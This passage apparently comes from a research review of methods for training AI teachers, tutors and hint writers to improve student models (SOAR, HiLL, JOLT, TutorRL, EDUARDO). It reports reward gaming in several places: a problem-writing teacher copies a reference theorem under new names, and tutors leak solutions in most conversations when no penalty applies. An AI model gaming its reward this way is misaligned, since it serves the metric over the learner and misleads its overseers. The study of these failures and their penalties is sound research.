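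Zhou and colleagues are the only outside group to have directly compared their own students with Sakana AI's. As of late 2026, no outside group appears to have published a replication of the teacher's training.

### Choosing among existing texts

If an untrained teacher already produces some good explanations, developers might only need a way to find them. In *Don't Discard Your Rollouts*, Tiwari, Strubell and Kolter (2026) studied the usually discarded solutions that a model writes during its own reinforcement learning. One of their runs, which trained a 4B model on mathematics, left 239,592 solutions, many of them correct.

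One way to choose a correct solution for each problem is to pick the one to which the student gives the highest average log-probability, which requires running the student on every saved solution. Another is to use the log-probabilities of the model that wrote the solutions, which are already recorded during training. This works as a substitute because the two models tend to give high probability to the same texts. On MATH 500, it beat a random choice by about 1.5 points, and using the student's log-probabilities added a little over one point more. For Gemma-2-2B, the student whose log-probabilities agreed least with those of the model that wrote the solutions, choosing by the student's log-probabilities beat Tiwari and colleagues' full method by 4.7 points with one set of solutions and 1.1 with another.

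The full method first trains the student on problems that the author always solved. On the remaining problems, it uses direct preference optimisation (DPO) to train the student to prefer correct solutions to incorrect ones. Without new text from the teacher, the students scored on average within half a point of those trained by ordinary distillation in mathematics, and about a point higher in coding. Each result comes from one training run.

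This kind of selection resembles the plausibility penalty more than the solution score, since it measures how natural the reasoning is to the student, not how strongly it points to the answer. It can ignore the answer because all the candidates are correct. *Failure Profiling and Reachable Trajectory Selection for Reasoning Distillation* (2026) argues that naturalness matters because a student can reproduce a step reliably only if it can also produce the steps before it, so small differences in style build up over a long text. *On-Policy Distillation with Best-of-N Teacher Rollout Selection* (2026) also chooses correct texts that suit the student, and reports consistent gains on three sets of competition problems.

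### Rewriting the student's own attempts

Because selection cannot improve on the best text available, *Beyond the Answer* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026) combines it with rewriting in a method called REDIST. The student first makes four attempts at a question, and a frozen copy of it picks the most useful one. A second model, which the method does not train, then rewrites that attempt in four ways. If the attempt was wrong, this model also gets the correct answer to help it repair the reasoning. The frozen copy reads each version, discards any that don't lead it to the right answer, and keeps the one that makes that answer most probable.

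Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on MuSiQue, a benchmark whose questions require combining facts from several supplied passages. They tested it on MuSiQue and two similar benchmarks, 2Wiki and HotpotQA. The table shows the percentage of answers that exactly matched the reference answer.

| Training text | MuSiQue | 2Wiki | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.2 | 51.6 | 50.3 |
| Correct answers only | 56.2 | 47.9 | 49.7 |
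| Student's own correct attempts | 42.6 | 52.1 | 51.2 |
| Attempts chosen by the frozen student | 55.2 | 57.7 | 55.0 |
| New reasoning, written without the attempt | 55.4 | 48.3 | 57.0 |
| REDIST | 58.4 | 68.6 | 63.3 |

On MuSiQue, most of the improvement over unselected attempts comes from choosing attempts by the frozen student's score. Rewriting matters more on the other two benchmarks. The rewriter also has to start from the student's attempt, since reasoning that the same model wrote from scratch scored 20 points lower on 2Wiki. Students seem to learn more from a text that keeps their approach and corrects it than from one that replaces it.

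On MuSiQue, training the student on bare answers worked almost as well as REDIST, but it made the student worse on the other benchmarks. Testing only on the training task would have missed most of the value of the reasoning. This is a reason to use tests such as Countdown, where the problems differ from those used to train the teacher.

REDIST also gave the rewriter the correct answer for failed attempts. Without these repairs, the 2Wiki score fell from 68.6% to 62.6%. The contrast with Lee and colleagues' findings may come from the task. These questions mostly require finding and connecting facts in the passages, which leaves less to derive than in competition mathematics. The rewriter also had an existing line of reasoning to correct, so it had less need to work backwards from the answer.

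The frozen student's approval still predicted the trained student's performance only imperfectly. When Li and colleagues switched the rewriter from a Qwen model to a Gemma model, repairs succeeded about equally often (61.8% and 62.2%), but the trained student's 2Wiki score was about six points lower. REDIST did better than training on answers alone or on unedited attempts for all four students they tested, including two from the Gemma family. They cite Sakana AI's teacher but did not compare REDIST with it.

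### What training the writer adds

Some methods train the writer using a student's response, and their experiments help separate the effect of that training from the effects of selection and rewriting. The earliest is COALITION, which Patnaik, Aggarwal and colleagues introduced in *It Helps to Take a Second Opinion* (2025), a few months before Sakana AI's paper. It uses two variants of one small model, which write reasoning for a question and then revise their own and each other's. A frozen model scores each text by the probability it assigns to the correct answer given that text, and DPO trains the variants to prefer the higher-scoring texts.

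This score is similar to Sakana AI's solution score, but COALITION has no plausibility penalty. The penalty is less necessary here because the writers never receive the answer, so they cannot copy it. However, they have to find the answer themselves, which is the difficulty Sakana AI wanted to avoid.

An 8B Llama model solved 81.1% of the grade-school problems in GSM8K with COALITION's reasoning in its prompt, compared with 75.9% without any reasoning. Accuracy fell to 78.2% when a model rated the texts directly, instead of the frozen model scoring them by the answer's probability. Patnaik and colleagues tested models only while they could read the reasoning, and did not train new students on it. Their results therefore support the score as a measure of how much the reasoning helps a model that can read it, but don't show whether it produces lasting learning.

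The rewriter in *From Solver Trajectories to Teaching Trajectories* produced training text for new students. GRPO trains it to turn DeepSeek-R1's reasoning into text that the student finds predictable, without changing the student's probabilities for the answer. A rewrite receives no reward if a judging model finds an abandoned line of reasoning in it. The trained rewriter then edited only the 8,819 of 30,000 texts that contained abandoned reasoning. The table shows averages for two students on six mathematics benchmarks and two general ones.

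| What happens to texts with failed steps | Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | Qwen2.5-7B, general | Llama 3.2 3B, mathematics | Llama 3.2 3B, general |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 51.80% | 56.34% | 31.45% | 54.48% |
| Untrained small model's text replaces them | 51.45% | 70.50% | 25.43% | 51.83% |
| Trained rewriter edits them | 54.22% | 71.07% | 33.92% | 55.83% |

The largest improvement in the table is almost 15 points, for the Qwen student on general questions. Little of it came from training the rewriter, because text from the same small model before training had nearly the same effect. Most of the gain came from avoiding the drop caused by training on R1's reasoning, before which the student had scored 69.95%. Training the rewriter mattered more in mathematics, where it added 2.8 points for the Qwen student and 8.5 for the Llama student. The untrained model's text had made the Llama student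 much worse.

Selection alone did less well here. Replacing the faulty texts with R1 texts that had no failed steps brought the Qwen student to 52.74% in mathematics and 57.55% on general questions. The trained rewriter's advantage over unedited R1 text held up in three training runs, with an average gain of 2.6 points in mathematics, so the evidence for it is stronger than the evidence for Sakana AI's results.

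Sakana AI tested only models from the Qwen family, but another experiment tested transfer between families. A rewriter whose reward came from a Qwen student still helped the Llama student, which scored 33.02% in mathematics, compared with 33.92% when the reward came from the same Llama model and 31.45% with no rewriting. Most of the benefit therefore carried over to the other family. *TraceForge* (2026) instead fits the text to the student by training a generator on reasoning from the student's model family, with a critic giving feedback on how well the text matches that family's style.

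None of these papers compares its method with Sakana AI's teacher, and their scores can't be compared because the students, data and benchmarks differ. The best available estimate of how much reinforcement learning improves Sakana AI's teacher is still the gap of about 3.6 points between the top-ranked explanations before training and the explanations after it. A second run could easily change that figure.

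Selecting the best of 16 explanations does not always take less computation than training the teacher, either. Selection for 16,710 problems requires about 267,000 explanations. Training took 128,000, and the trained teacher then wrote only one per problem for the 7B students. Generating text takes up most of the training time, so if the explanations are of similar length, training takes less computation once a developer has more than about 8,500 problems to explain. For 1,000 problems, selection needs only an eighth as many explanations as the training run.

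## Rewarding a teacher for a student that is itself being trained

A more direct reward than Sakana AI's would be how much a student improves on other problems after training on the teacher's text. The effect of a single text would be too small to measure this way, so several groups in 2026 scored many texts together or estimated what the student would learn from each.

### SOAR's two training loops

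*Teaching Models to Teach Themselves* (Sundaram, Quan and colleagues, 2026) introduced SOAR, which measures the student's improvement directly. Its teacher writes practice problems with answers rather than explanations. SOAR is meant to help a model with problems so hard that it never solves them, where ordinary reinforcement learning has no correct answers to reinforce.

Sundaram and colleagues gave Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, 128 attempts at each problem in three collections of competition mathematics. They kept only the problems it failed every time, and split these into a training half and a test half. The teacher and the student both start as copies of this model. An outer loop trains the teacher, and each of its steps contains an inner loop that trains students:

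1. The teacher writes 256 problems with answers, which the training code divides into four sets of 64.
2. Four copies of the student train on each set by reinforcement learning. Each copy trains for ten steps, with eight problems per step.
3. Each copy attempts 64 hard problems from the training half. The set's reward is the rise in accuracy over the student before this training, averaged over the four copies.
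4. Every problem in a set receives the set's reward. Reinforcement learning then makes the teacher more likely to write problems like those in the better sets, and the next step begins again from the original student.

The teacher is never given the hard problems. Its prompt lists topics such as algebra and geometry and contains an instruction to write one original problem. In early trials, the prompt also contained sample problems, and the teacher often just copied them.

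If the average reward over three steps exceeds one percentage point, one of the trained copies replaces the student, and later gains are measured from that copy's higher performance. In one run, the reward dropped after this replacement because problems that had helped the old student helped the new one less. The second replacement came at about step 86. Each run ended with between 128 and 256 problems collected from the sets that led to replacements.

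### What the student gained

Sundaram and colleagues then trained new students on the collected problems together with the hard training problems. The table shows the percentage of hard test problems that a student solved at least once in 32 attempts. The figures for OlympiadBench are ranges because two kinds of teacher wrote problems for it, one rewarded on MATH and the other on HARP.

| Training problems | MATH | HARP | OlympiadBench |
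|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 7.5% | 6.4% | 5.8% |
| Hard problems only | 9.6% | 8.2% | 6.9% |
| Hard problems and 128 from a teacher rewarded for difficulty | 14.1% | 9.6% | 9.1% |
| Hard problems and 128 from the trained SOAR teacher | 19.1% | 11.2% | 9.0–11.1% |
| Hard problems and SOAR's collected problems | 18.9% | 12.3% | 10.6–12.0% |
| Hard problems and 128 existing MATH problems | 21.8% | 11.9% | 14.6% |
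| Hard problems and all 6,750 MATH training problems | 22.0% | 16.2% | 13.1% |

Training with SOAR's problems roughly doubled the student's score on MATH compared with training on hard problems alone. Extra computation did not explain the gain, since giving the student four times as many attempts per hard problem raised its score only to 12.4%. The student was still weak, solving 1.7% of the hard MATH problems on a single attempt, up from 0.5%.

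A random selection of 128 existing problems worked about as well as SOAR's problems, or better, on all three collections. SOAR is therefore useful mainly in fields that lack suitable easier problems, and competition mathematics already has them. The experiment still shows that a model can write useful practice for problems it cannot solve. The trained teacher was no better than the original model at solving the hard problems itself.

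Training the teacher mostly made it more reliable. Some students that learned from an untrained teacher's problems did as well as those with a trained teacher, but results on MATH varied more among the students of untrained teachers. On OlympiadBench, which no teacher had trained for, the two groups' results overlapped more.

### Difficulty as a substitute for progress

Many earlier systems reward a problem setter for difficulty, because measuring difficulty requires only the student's attempts at the new problems. Sundaram and colleagues tested a common version, in which the reward is 1 minus the student's success rate, or zero if the student always fails. A problem setter can earn a high reward this way without helping the student with anything else.

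One of the three teachers trained with the difficulty reward wrote problems that did little or nothing to help students learn the hard problems. The difficulty reward also narrowed the range of problems. The untrained teacher scored 34.9 on a measure of how many distinct concepts a set of 128 problems covers, while SOAR's teachers scored 32.0 and 34.7, and the difficulty-trained teachers scored 10.8.

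The advantage of rewarding measured progress is clearer in this diversity than in the students' scores. On MATH, students of the difficulty-trained teachers averaged 14.1%, with a standard deviation of 7.5 points, while students of SOAR's teachers averaged 19.1%, with a standard deviation of 3.7 points. There were only three or four teachers of each kind, so one bad teacher has a large effect on the average.

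### Well-posed problems with wrong answers

Many of SOAR's most useful problems came with wrong answers. One problem was to find x in f(x) = (x² + 1)/(x − 1), with no value given for f(x), and the answer provided was 2. Sundaram and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 judge whether each problem was well-posed, meaning complete and solvable, and whether its answer was correct.

| Source of problems | Well-posed | Correct answer | Distinct concepts |
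|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained teacher | 53.6% | 23.2% | 34.9 |
| Teacher rewarded for difficulty | 63.5% | 55.5% | 10.8 |
| Trained SOAR teacher | 70.0% | 36.5% | 32.0–34.7 |
| SOAR's collected problems | 64.6% | 32.8% | 28.3 |

They conclude that well-posed questions matter more than correct answers. The table clearly shows that correctness was not decisive, since the difficulty-trained teachers gave the most correct answers and produced weaker students. It gives less support to the claim about well-posed questions. The difficulty-trained teachers' problems were almost as often well-posed as SOAR's collected ones, so the difference in student performance must come from something else, probably diversity.

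These are also only correlations between properties of the problems and the students' results. A direct test would be to correct the wrong answers in SOAR's problems and train new students on the corrected versions, which might well improve the students further.

### The computing cost, and a cheaper estimate

A SOAR run with a 3-billion-parameter model used 32 GPUs for 48 to 60 hours, or 1,536 to 1,920 GPU-hours. Each of the 200 steps trained 16 copies of the student and produced at most four different rewards, so each reward took about two GPU-hours.

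*CompassPlay* (2026) replaces the inner loop with an estimate. It calculates how the student's weights would change if the student trained on a new problem, and how they should change to make the known solutions of some reference problems more probable. The teacher's reward is the cosine of the angle between these two directions, which is 1 if they coincide and 0 if they are unrelated. The reason for comparing directions is that, for a small training step of size η,

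fall in reference loss ≈ η · ⟨g, g_ref⟩,

where g and g_ref are the gradients for the new problem and the reference problems, and the brackets stand for their inner product. The reference loss is the average negative log-probability of the solution tokens. The reward therefore uses the same quantity as Sakana AI's solution score, but estimates how it would change through learning instead of measuring it while the student reads an explanation. In principle, the same calculation could score explanations.

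In a test with a 7-billion-parameter coding model, the teacher wrote programming tasks, and 32 mathematics problems served as the reference. Over three runs, the student averaged 58.4% on coding and 50.4% on mathematics, compared with 56.9% and 47.7% under a difficulty reward. However, computing gradients made each step slower. When both methods had used 69 GPU-hours, the leads were only about one point in coding and 0.7 points in mathematics.

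*CompassPlay* also includes a rerun of SOAR, which took 109 GPU-hours for 20 steps. The student's score fell from 46.6% to 42.2% in coding and from 40.5% to 33.2% in mathematics. The rerun confirms that SOAR needs a lot of compute, but it is weak evidence of how well SOAR works, because developers of a competing method ran it only once, for a tenth of the original number of steps and with several changes to the recipe.

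The gradient reward can encourage copying. In a version for theorem proving, the teacher's prompt included the reference theorem, and the teacher learned to copy it under new names. Multiplying the reward by a measure of novelty largely stopped this.

### HiLL: hints for problems where every attempt failed

Hints are another way to make hard problems learnable. *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes HiLL, which trains a hint writer and a student at the same time. The student makes eight attempts at each problem. If all eight fail, GRPO has no signal, so the hint writer is given the problem, one of the failed attempts and the reference solution, and writes four hints. The student then makes eight new attempts with each hint.

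The first of HiLL's two scores measures whether a hint is likely to produce a mixture of right and wrong answers, which GRPO needs. If the student succeeds with probability p_h when it has the hint, the chance that eight attempts include both is

1 − p_hⁿ − (1 − p_h)ⁿ, with n = 8.

The score is highest when half the attempts succeed, and zero when they all fail or all succeed. A hint that gives away the whole solution can therefore score zero.

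A high first score does not mean that the student will do better once the hint is gone. In Xia and colleagues' example, "try factoring the left-hand side" suggests a step that the student might have thought of, while a hint containing the finished factorisation does the step for it. Their second score separates the two by looking at the student's correct attempts. For each one, it compares the log-probability of the text with and without the hint in the prompt:

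ρ = log P(attempt | problem, hint) − log P(attempt | problem).

They call this difference hint reliance. It resembles Sakana AI's plausibility penalty, but it applies to the student's own reasoning instead of the teacher's text. A hint can therefore be arbitrarily surprising, as long as it leads to solutions that the student could plausibly have written without it.

### What the second score guarantees

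Xia and colleagues prove a connection between reliance and success without the hint. Let p be the student's chance of success on the problem alone. The probability of a correct attempt is the chance of succeeding at all times the probability of that particular attempt among the correct ones. Applying this with and without the hint, and averaging ρ over correct attempts written with the hint, gives

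ρ = log(p_h / p) + KL(correct attempts with the hint ‖ correct attempts without it).

A KL divergence is never negative, so

p ≥ p_h · e^(−ρ).

For example, if half of the hinted attempts succeed and the average reliance is 2, the student must have at least a 6.8% chance of solving the problem without the hint.

This guarantee applies to the student before training and doesn't establish how much the student will gain from training on the hinted attempts. HiLL also divides the reliance by the length of the attempt so that long attempts don't dominate, but the guarantee depends on the total. A reliance of 0.03 per token adds up to 30 over 1,000 tokens, which makes the guaranteed chance of success practically zero. The second score is better understood as a way of ranking hints, and experiments have to show whether the ranking is useful.

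The reward is the first score multiplied by e^(−ρ̄/0.3), where ρ̄ is the reliance per token and negative values count as zero. Three invented hints show the effect.

| Hint | Successes in 8 | First score | Reliance per token | Second score | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General strategy | 1 | 0.66 | 0.03 | 0.90 | 0.59 |
| First steps worked out | 4 | 0.99 | 0.20 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Nearly the whole solution | 8 | 0 | not needed | not needed | 0 |

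The general strategy scores higher, although it helps the student less often. The hint writer trains with GRPO on the rewards for its four hints. The student trains on the attempts it made with the best hint, which stays in its prompt during training.

### HiLL's results

Xia and colleagues used a hint writer with 4 billion parameters and tested the students without hints. The table shows average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks and two general ones. In SAGE, an earlier method, the student writes its own hints from the reference solution without being trained to write them.

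| Training | Llama 3B, mathematics | Llama 3B, general | Qwen 7B, mathematics | Qwen 7B, general |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.8% | 22.5% | 37.8% | 46.7% |
| GRPO without hints | 21.9% | 33.1% | 41.1% | 47.4% |
| SAGE | 23.9% | 34.0% | 42.3% | 48.6% |
| HiLL, first score only | 23.7% | 34.5% | 42.7% | 49.2% |
| HiLL, both scores | 24.6% | 35.3% | 44.2% | 51.0% |

The last two rows differ only in the hint writer's reward. Adding the second score raised accuracy by 0.8 to 1.8 points. Without it, the student's reliance on hints rose steadily during training.

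HiLL's lead over the other methods is less certain. Xia and colleagues took those methods' results from the SAGE paper, and for HiLL they reported the checkpoint with the best benchmark accuracy, which favours checkpoints that scored well by chance. They also did not compare the methods at equal computing time, although HiLL's steps took 3.8 times as long as GRPO's for the Llama model and 2.6 times as long for the Qwen model.

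The second score also made the hints shorter and less mathematical. For a geometry problem about a moving line segment, the full method produced an 18-word hint to introduce a parameter and then eliminate it. With the first score alone, the hint was 108 words long and set up the equations. But one hint presented as conceptual gives the expected length of a diagonal as "just above 25", and the exact answer is 25, so low reliance evidently does not prevent a hint from suggesting the answer.

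### One model as teacher and student

SOAR and HiLL use separate weights for the teacher and the student. Cetin and colleagues proposed training a single model in both roles, so that it learns from its own explanations. The closest widely used method is on-policy self-distillation, which Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Self-Distilled Reasoner*, but its teacher doesn't write explanations.

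As in other forms of on-policy distillation, the model first acts as the student and writes an attempt, seeing only the question. The same model then acts as the teacher and is given this attempt, with the reference solution in its prompt. At each position in the attempt, the teacher assigns probabilities to the next token, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

This reverses the scoring in Sakana AI's method. The teacher's log-probabilities score the student's text, and the result changes the student. In the simplest version, each token that the student wrote receives the advantage

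A = log P(token | question, solution, attempt so far) − log P(token | question, attempt so far).

Suppose the problem is to differentiate 3x² + 2x − 5 and evaluate the result at x = 2. The student has written "6x" and gives "+" a probability of 0.6 and "−" a probability of 0.3. When the model can see the solution, it gives them probabilities of 0.95 and 0.01. Writing "+" therefore earns an advantage of 0.46, and writing "−" earns −3.40. This feedback shows where the mistake happens, which GRPO's feedback does not.

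In self-distillation, the student can learn even from unfinished attempts. Zhao and colleagues stopped its attempts after 1,024 tokens, while GRPO allowed up to 16,000. After the same number of steps, a 1.7-billion-parameter model still did better on every benchmark with self-distillation than with GRPO. Within 100 steps, more than half of the GRPO batches contained only equal rewards, which provide no training signal.

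### Where a teacher with the solution misleads

A model that knows the solution can give poor advice to one that does not. Zhao and colleagues found that the teacher and student disagreed far more about a few stylistic words than about mathematics, so they capped the influence of any single token. *Speculative Self-Distillation enables Efficient Knowledge Internalization* (2026) found that when the student is already on a wrong path, a teacher reading its text predicts much the same continuation and so offers little correction. Some researchers doubt that giving the teacher the solution helps it pass on knowledge at all. *Privileged Teachers Were Never About Teaching Knowledge* (2026) describes such teachers as "thinking switches".

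Most versions prevent the distillation loss from changing the teacher. *DemoPSD* (2026) explains that the teacher could otherwise reduce the disagreement by moving towards the student and ignoring the solution. In the version that *Privileged Solutions or Context-Induced Teacher Behavior?* (2026) examines, the teacher is a frozen copy of the original model, so its only advantage over the student is access to the solution.

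By contrast, *A Good Self-Teacher Meets the Student Where They Are* (Ardywibowo, Dalal and Jiao, 2026) trains the teacher role too. It defines a good teacher as one that is reward-consistent, meaning that learning from it changes the student's weights in the same direction as reinforcement learning on the student's own expected reward would. The definition does not depend on how well the teacher itself solves problems.

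One teacher that satisfies this condition chooses the next token a, after text s, with probability

T(a | s) = P(a | s) · exp( A(s, a) / β ) / Z(s).

P is the student's own probability, and Z(s) makes the probabilities add up to 1. A(s, a) is how much choosing a changes the student's expected reward if the student, not the teacher, writes the rest. The constant β controls how far the teacher departs from the student.

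In an invented example, β = 0.2 and the choice of approach is a single token. The reference solution uses a clever substitution, but the student can rarely continue from it.

| Next step | Student's probability | Student's success afterwards | Ideal teacher's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expand the brackets | 70% | 20% | 25.2% |
| Factor the expression | 28% | 60% | 74.4% |
| Use the clever substitution | 2% | 10% | 0.4% |

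An ordinary model with the solution in its prompt would probably favour the substitution, and the student would learn to start something it can't finish. The ideal teacher recommends factoring. Like the ideal teacher under Sakana AI's reward, it reweights what the student might have written. Its weights depend on whether the student goes on to succeed, whereas those under Sakana AI's reward depend on how probable a fixed solution becomes.

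### Training both roles together

Computing A(s, a) exactly is impractical because it would require many continuations from every token, so Ardywibowo and colleagues use an approximation called JOLT. In the teacher role, the model sees the solution, writes its own answers, and receives a reward for correct ones minus a KL penalty for departing from the student. In the student role, it learns from the teacher's probabilities on its own attempts. The correctness reward encourages the teacher to use the solution, while the KL penalty discourages it from solving problems in ways the student could not. A variant, JOLT+, also rewards the student for correct answers.

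The table shows average results, mostly over three runs per method. The tests cover competition mathematics, programming (LiveCodeBench) and tasks that require using several applications (AppWorld). Penaloza and colleagues also train both roles, but their student learns from the teacher's text, while the student in JOLT learns from its own.

| Method | MATH | LiveCodeBench | AppWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
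| GRPO | 68.4% | 46.1% | 62.2% |
| On-policy self-distillation | 61.2% | 45.3% | 29.5% |
| Penaloza and colleagues' method | 42.3% | 38.2% | 59.9% |
| JOLT | 72.1% | 47.6% | 51.9% |
| JOLT+ | 72.6% | 49.1% | 72.1% |

Ordinary self-distillation finished below GRPO on every test here, although Zhao and colleagues had found it better. On MATH, Ardywibowo and colleagues also saw self-distillation learn faster at first, but it then levelled off while GRPO kept improving. A short comparison can therefore favour self-distillation, which may explain the different results.

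JOLT reached 63.4% on MATH with about a thirteenth of the tokens that GRPO generated, but on AppWorld it did worse than GRPO unless the student was also rewarded for its own success. The LiveCodeBench figures come from the training problems with additional tests, so they do not measure performance on new problems.

In an ablation on MATH after 75 steps, ordinary self-distillation scored 63.0%. Adding rewards for the student's own correct answers raised this to 66.5%, training the teacher instead raised it to 72.1%, and doing both raised it to 73.8%.

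This is good evidence that training in the teacher role helps, but not necessarily that the teacher's feedback improves. Both roles share the same weights, so practice at solving problems while seeing the solution may improve the student directly. The mathematical guarantee doesn't establish that the feedback improves either, because it applies to the ideal teacher and a fixed student, while in JOLT every update to the teacher also changes the student.

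### Scores while reading and gains after training

These methods and Sakana AI's differ in how much learning takes place before the teacher gets its reward.

| Method | What determines the teacher's reward | Learning before the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Sakana AI's teacher | Probability of the solution after an explanation, minus the plausibility penalty | None |
| HiLL | Success with a hint, and how plausible the successful attempts are without it | None on the hint being scored |
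| JOLT | The teacher's own success, minus its distance from the student | None on the text being scored |
| CompassPlay | Predicted effect of one small training step | Simulated |
| SOAR | Accuracy on other problems after ten training steps | Real but short |

If Sakana AI's training took two days on its eight GPUs, each of the 128,000 rewards took about 11 GPU-seconds. Each of SOAR's rewards took about two GPU-hours, over 600 times as long, even though its student was less than half the size.

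SOAR's rewards are also noisier than a frozen student's scores. Each reward depends on chance in the training of four students, and very few attempts at hard problems succeed. The gain of one percentage point that triggers a new student is fewer than three extra correct answers in 256 attempts. All 64 problems in a set receive the same reward, so a useless problem in a good set is still rewarded.

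A frozen student gives a precise score, but that score can measure the wrong thing. Ardywibowo and colleagues observed the same trade-off in the student's training signal. They compared each method's weight updates with a careful estimate of the direction that would most increase the student's reward. GRPO's updates were right on average but varied widely. Ordinary self-distillation's updates varied little but drifted further from the right direction as training went on. JOLT's updates had low variance and a smaller error. The analysis covered only one run per method.

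No experiment has trained the same teacher once with a reading-time score and once with the student's measured gains, so we don't know how much the extra computation improves results. HiLL comes closest. Its first score depends only on how the student does with the hint in view, and adding an estimate of how much carries over without the hint improved results by one or two points. For explanations, the only direct evidence is Cetin and colleagues' finding that higher-scoring texts produced better students, but they tested this before training the teacher to raise the score.

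A developer could combine the two approaches by using the frozen student to reward every explanation and occasionally training a student to check that higher rewards still lead to more learning. Sakana AI's teacher trained for 125 steps, so a check every 25 steps would require five student training runs, compared with the 3,200 that SOAR needed.

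## Tutors rewarded for what the student can do after a conversation

Unlike a written explanation, a tutor that holds a conversation can find out where the student is stuck and adjust its help. To train such a tutor, developers let a tutor model talk for several turns with a student model whose weights are frozen, then test the student and base the tutor's reward on the result. Because the student's weights don't change, it can benefit from the conversation only through the text it can still see during the test. The kind of help that earns a reward therefore depends on which problem the test uses and how much of the conversation stays visible.

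The main methods have the student write several solutions after the conversation and reward the tutor based on how many are correct. This reward is noisier and sparser than one based on log-probabilities, but it counts a correct solution however it is worded.

### Retesting the same problem

Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025), in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen tutor to help an 8-billion-parameter Llama student. Later papers call the method TutorRL or PedagogicalRL. Unlike Sakana AI's teacher, this tutor is given only the problem and has to work out the solution itself. On the mathematics problems in the dataset, the tutor alone is right 66% of the time and the student 25%.

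Either the student opens with an attempt or the tutor starts, and they talk for up to 16 turns. The student then writes eight full solutions to the same problem, with the whole conversation still in its context. A separate judge model checks the conversation for leaked answers and for poor teaching style, giving two verdicts on each. The reward is

r = s − λ · [1 if any verdict is a rejection, otherwise 0],

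where s is the share of correct solutions. GRPO compares eight conversations about each problem.

The penalty is necessary because telling the student the answer is the easiest way to raise s. Suppose the student solves the problem in five of eight attempts after good guidance, and in all eight after hearing the answer. The reward for guidance is 0.625. The reward for telling is 1 with λ = 0, but only 0.25 with λ = 0.75 if the judge detects the leak. With λ = 0.75, telling still has a higher average reward than guidance if the judge catches less than half of the leaks. With λ = 1.5, that threshold falls to a quarter.

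| Tutor | Rise in the student's accuracy | Conversations that leaked the solution |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 11.3 points | 29.3% |
| λ = 0 | 36.2 points | 89.5% |
| λ = 0.5 | 30.9 points | 25.1% |
| λ = 0.75 | 25.3 points | 10.6% |
| λ = 1 | 24.7 points | 18.4% |
| λ = 1.25 | 29.1 points | 15.1% |
| λ = 1.5 | 21.2 points | 5.4% |
| Judge's verdicts only | 7.6 points | 3.4% |

With no penalty, the student's accuracy rises to about 60%, close to the 66% that the tutor achieves alone. This is roughly what we would expect if the student mostly copied the tutor's answers. A larger λ generally means fewer leaks and a smaller rise in accuracy, but the tutor trained with λ = 1 leaked more than the one with λ = 0.75 and raised accuracy slightly less, so neighbouring settings may differ only by chance.

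Avoiding leaks is not enough to make a good tutor. Google's LearnLM 2.0, a model specialised for teaching, leaked in 0.9% of conversations but raised the student's accuracy by only 4.3 points.

In an example that Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues present as good guidance, the tutor gives the student a wrong answer. The student has pressed the square root key instead of the square key, got 9, and must work out what the right key would have given. The tutor says the correct answer is 81, adds "But remember, we're not giving the answer away", and then praises the student for repeating the answer. The student had entered 81, so the right answer is 81², or 6,561. The share of correct solutions would presumably reveal this mistake, but the judge can miss it because its instructions cover only leaks and style, not whether the tutor's mathematics is right.

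### Help that does not carry over to new problems

A student can also improve on the problem it has just discussed without improving on the next one. In *AI Assistants Overassist*, Teo, Jain and colleagues (2026) measured both kinds of improvement with four existing models as tutors, including GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V3.2. The tutor read a Qwen student's reasoning 50 characters at a time and could interrupt once with a message.

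The tutors interrupted 90% of the attempts, on average after 18% of the student's reasoning. GPT-5.2 interrupted 98% of the attempts that would have succeeded anyway. The tutors' messages turned 25.5% of the interrupted attempts from wrong to right and 5.4% from right to wrong, a net gain of 20 percentage points.

The student then tried a related problem that required the same skill. It could still see the earlier problem, the tutor's message and its own corrected reasoning, which made the test easier than one without them. Compared with a student that saw nothing beforehand, its accuracy changed by −2 points in mathematics, −4 in code debugging and +4 on brain teasers. None of these differences was significant. A student that saw only its own unaided attempt had almost the same results (−1, −3 and +3 points). With 100 new problems per subject, a gain of a few points could have gone undetected,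 but there was no gain close to 20 points on the new problems.

Teo and colleagues suggest that the messages were too specific to the original problem. They also had 50 people act as tutors on 30 of the brain teasers. The people waited until about 74% of the reasoning was visible, while the models waited until 24% on the same puzzles. The people revealed the full solution in 5.4% of their messages, compared with 14.2% for the models. The test on new problems covered only the models' messages, so the human hints might not have carried over either.

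### A new problem, with the tutor's words hidden

*The Assistance Dilemma* (Macina, Kapur and Sachan, 2026) introduces EDUARDO, a method developed after TutorRL that changes the post-test in both respects. The student attempts a new variant of the problem, and the code replaces each of the tutor's messages with "(hidden)". The student can still read its own messages.

Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the variants by changing the numbers or the story but keeping the solution method. One problem is to add up the prime factors of 85,085, which gives 53. Its variant uses 34,034, which gives 50. The transfer can be very near. Both numbers are divisible by 7, 11, 13 and 17, so a student with the first factorisation in its notes has most of the second.

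Before any conversation, the student makes 16 attempts at the variant, and its share of correct answers is the pre-test score. It makes another 16 attempts after the conversation. The normalised gain is

g = (post − pre) / (1 − pre) if post is higher than pre, and

g = post − pre otherwise.

Dividing by 1 − pre expresses an improvement as a share of the improvement that was possible.

| Correct before | Correct after | Calculation | Normalised gain |
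|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 16 | 10 of 16 | 0.375 / 0.75 | 0.5 |
| 8 of 16 | 12 of 16 | 0.25 / 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 of 16 | 2 of 16 | 0.125 − 0.25 | −0.125 |

Training compares conversations in groups of 16 that share a problem and a pre-test score, so the division cannot change how the gains within a group rank. It mainly affects the size of a gain relative to the fixed penalty of −0.2, which replaces the gain if the conversation fails either of two checks.

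A judge model makes both checks by a majority of three votes. A tutor fails the correctness check by making a false statement, confirming a wrong step or leaving a student's mistake uncorrected. It fails the other check by giving away the solution, either by stating the answer, or by naming the key method before the student has tried anything. This applies even to hints phrased as questions, so "what do you get when you factor out x?" fails if factoring is the key step. Conversations that pass both checks keep their gain, but a positive gain is reduced if the tutor writes or thinks for too long.

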